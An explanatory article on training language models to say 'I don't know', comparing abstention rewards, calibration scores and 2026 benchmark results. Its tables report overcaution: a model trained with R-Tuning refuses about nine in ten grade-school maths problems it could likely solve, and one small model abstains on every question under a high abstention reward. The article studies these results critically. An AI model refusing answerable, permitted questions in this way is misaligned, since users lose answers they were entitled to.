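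In a newer measurement, the consistency check kept about 86 percent of the right answers and 32 percent of the wrong ones for both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. For Claude, it kept 92 percent of the right answers but also 67 percent of the wrong ones. Claude had abstained on a third of the questions before the check, so its remaining errors may have been consistent ones, which this check cannot catch.

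Even before training to abstain, small models also give a usable signal of what they don't know. In *TruthRL*, researchers at the University of Virginia and Meta sampled several answers per question from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and took the most common response. With more samples, the model gave more right answers, abstained more often and hallucinated less. After either supervised fine-tuning on true answers or reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward, the model almost never abstained, and taking more samples reduced hallucinations much less.

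The confidence that models state in words has been a poorer guide to whether their answers are correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, where models must state their confidence, most had calibration errors above 70 percent, according to Kalai and colleagues. No reported accuracy on the test was above 30 percent at the time, so these models were typically very sure of answers they usually got wrong. The figures predate the newest models, and the questions are unusually hard.

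### Giving abstention its own score

R-Tuning, a 2024 supervised fine-tuning method, teaches a model to say "I don't know" to questions it could not answer before training. *TruthRL* tested a version that samples 256 answers to each training question and changes the target answer to "I don't know" if none is right.

Their own method also uses GRPO, with rewards of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the threshold rule with $t=0.5$. Suppose a model writes eight responses, of which two are right, two abstain and four are wrong. The average reward is −0.25, and the advantages are +1.51 for a right answer, +0.30 for abstaining and −0.90 for a wrong answer. If instead four are right and two are wrong, the advantage of abstaining becomes −0.30. Training therefore encourages abstention on a question exactly when wrong answers to it outnumber right ones, whereas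 a right-or-wrong reward never encourages abstention.

The researchers trained the models on one set of questions, CRAG, and tested them on CRAG and three others. These are average percentages for Llama 3.1 8B answering from memory, with the shares of abstentions calculated from the other two columns:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Supervised, true answers only | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0 |
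| R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0 |
| Three-valued reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |

The model trained with R-Tuning and the one trained with the three-valued reward abstained about equally often, but the second gave 11 percentage points more right answers and 13 fewer wrong ones. It had learned much better when to abstain. The researchers re-implemented R-Tuning themselves, and its inventors might have got better results with it.

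Compared with the untrained model, the three-valued reward cut Llama's wrong answers by more than half, while right answers fell by about one per hundred questions. Qwen 2.5 7B lost more right answers, which fell from 22.7 to 18.6 percent, while wrong ones fell from 61.4 to 12.9 percent. When Llama could read retrieved documents, right answers rose from 37.7 to 44.4 percent and wrong ones fell from 54.1 to 18.8 percent. Training can improve both numbers when the answer is available, but when the models relied on memory alone, most of the change came from saying "I don't know".

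### Other topics and needless refusals

Training a model to abstain on one set of questions could make it refuse everything that looks unfamiliar. The researchers tested this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems quite unlike the factual questions in the training data:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0 | 16.3 | 0.7 |
| Supervised, true answers only | 16.3 | 83.7 | 0 |
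| R-Tuning | 2.4 | 6.4 | 91.3 |
| Three-valued reward | 84.6 | 12.7 | 2.7 |

The model trained with R-Tuning refused nine in ten problems, nearly all of which it could presumably have solved before. But supervised training on true answers alone also reduced accuracy, to 16 percent, so something in the supervised training damaged the model's arithmetic whether or not the examples included refusals. Training with the three-valued reward did not cause this damage, and the model also learned to abstain on the three factual tests it was not trained on. On the hardest of them, MuSiQue, wrong answers from memory fell from 64.7 to 16.0 percent and right ones from 10.5 to 8.2 percent.

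Good transfer to new questions suggests that the model had learned to respond to its uncertainty rather than to the topics in its training data. But the main comparison covers only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and three of the four factual tests use fairly similar questions.

### Setting the reward

Developers can move the threshold by changing the reward for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention $r$, answering pays when $2p-1>r$, or

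$$p>\frac{1+r}{2}.$$

Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 therefore correspond to thresholds of 25, 50 and 75 percent. *TruthRL* compared these on CRAG, with documents available. The last column is the score per hundred questions if an error costs 3 points, which is arithmetic from the published percentages:

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 | −23.0 |
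| 0 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 | +3.1 |

The paper concludes that a reward of zero for abstaining works best, but it measures success as right answers minus wrong ones, the same rule used in training. If each wrong answer instead loses 3 points, the more cautious model does better and is the only one that beats always abstaining. A developer who trains a fixed threshold into a model has to decide in advance how bad errors are.

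Too high a reward can remove every answer. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth option. These are the results for different abstention rewards:

| Model | Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 2B | −0.5 | 49.1 | 50.8 | 0 |
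| | −0.25 | 46.4 | 46.4 | 7.0 |
| | 0 | 15.0 | 6.0 | 78.0 |
| | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen 3 4B | −0.5 | 60.6 | 39.3 | 0 |
| | −0.25 | 60.0 | 33.3 | 6.5 |
| | 0 | 55.7 | 27.0 | 16.0 |
| | 0.3 | 48.0 | 10.3 | 41.0 |

The models' initial accuracy may explain why only the smaller one collapsed. Before training, and without the fifth option, Granite got 46.8 percent of questions right and 53.2 percent wrong, so answering everything would score −0.06 points per question, while always abstaining would score 0.3. Always abstaining was therefore its best policy unless it could identify the questions it was likely to get right. Qwen got 67.5 percent right, so answering everything would score 0.35 points per question, more than always abstaining.

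Even Qwen's result is poor for some purposes. Before training, with the option to abstain, it answered 65.4 percent of questions correctly and 27.3 percent incorrectly. Training with a reward of 0.3 for abstaining lowered both figures by about 17 points. This reward implies that the model should answer only when it is at least 65 percent likely to be right, so withholding those answers was reasonable, since only about half of them were right. But the gap between right and wrong answers hardly changed. Training with a reward of zero lowered the share of right answers by about 10 points and avoided almost no errors. Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions, so differences of several points may be chance.

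On open-ended mathematics, the untrained Granite model said "I don't know" to only 0.03 percent of the problems, although the prompt allowed it. Reinforcement learning therefore had almost no abstentions to strengthen, and the trained model never abstained. It did become more accurate, getting 66 percent of the problems right and 34 percent wrong.

To get the model to start abstaining, the researchers first fine-tuned it on data in which a random 30 percent of the answers had been replaced by "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, it answered 35 percent of questions correctly and 26 percent incorrectly, and abstained on 39 percent. They count this as a success because it made half as many errors as the untrained model. But compared with reinforcement learning alone, the share of right answers was 31 percentage points lower and the share of wrong answers only 8 points lower. Kang and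 colleagues had found that a model trained on randomly assigned refusals learns how often to abstain but not when, and the later reinforcement learning does not seem to have fixed this.

### Rewarding an honest probability

A model could also answer every question and state how likely it is to be right, leaving the user to decide which answers to trust. *Beyond Binary Rewards*, by Damani and colleagues (2025), trains models towards this by including a Brier score in the reward. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability $q$ and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is $p$, the expected score is

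$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2$$
$$=(q-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

Only the first term depends on $q$, and it is smallest when $q=p$. Since a lower Brier score is better, the model does best by stating the true probability. For a guess at a random birthday, a stated confidence of 1 in 365 gives an expected penalty of about 0.003, while a stated confidence of 90 percent gives about 0.81.

Suppose the reward is 1 point for a right answer minus the Brier score. If the model honestly reports the probability $p$ it assigns to its answer being right, its expected reward is $p-p(1-p)=p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model still does best by giving the answer to which it assigns the highest probability. It has no incentive to give a clearly wrong answer with a stated probability of zero, because the perfect Brier score would come with a total reward of 0.

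This reward doesn't teach the model to abstain, because even a hopeless guess earns slightly more than zero on average. But software can hide any answer whose stated probability falls below a threshold, and a developer can change that threshold without retraining the model. The main weakness is that without such a filter, readers have to see and use the probabilities themselves. Kalai and colleagues also point out that it would sound odd for a model to say it is 1/365 certain of a birthday.

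### Frontier models in 2026

Scores that penalise errors have become more common. According to Kalai and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report published with the model in 2026, uses a net score that gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers, uses a similar score in its AA-Omniscience benchmark. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and business. Its net score runs from −100 to 100, and zero means as many wrong answers as right ones.

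The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, defined as

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{not attempted}} .$$

Because this formula leaves out right answers, the hallucination rate can differ greatly from the share of a model's answers that are false. A model that gets 90 questions right and 10 wrong has a hallucination rate of 100 percent, because it never abstained. A model that gets 10 right and 9 wrong and abstains on 81 has a rate of 10 percent, although nearly half of its answers are false. In early September 2026, the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* table was 1 percent, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that was not among the top models for accuracy or net score.

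Net scores have risen quickly. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to low hallucination rates, and the strong results of OpenAI and xAI mainly to accuracy. According to Artificial Analysis, in April 2026 GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57 percent, and Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17 percent. By early September, GPT-6 Astra had the highest net score, at 44, and Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67 percent.

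In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of the test, which removed questions that had become too easy and so lowered most models' scores. In the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Models score almost the same on the public and private questions, so memorised test answers probably don't explain the ranking.

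The published figures don't include every measure for each model, but we can work out most of the rest. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, then:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% | 46 |

Fable has the highest accuracy in the test, but when it doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer about two thirds of the time instead of abstaining. Carbon is somewhat less accurate and abstains far more often. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 percent. It is not among the top three for net score, so it can't be right on more than about 48 percent of questions.

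Fable gives more right answers and more wrong ones than the other model, so it scores higher only if the penalty for an error is less than about 0.54 points, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 35 percent. The comparison could change if the models were told the penalty, because Fable might then abstain more.

It is hard to tell how much of the progress since 2025 comes from training models to abstain, because accuracy has also risen and the models differ in size, data and every stage of training. The incentives that Kalai and colleagues criticised have begun to change. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now includes AA-Omniscience among the nine tests in its headline index. This gives developers who want a high ranking some reason to train models to abstain, though the other eight tests may still reward guessing.
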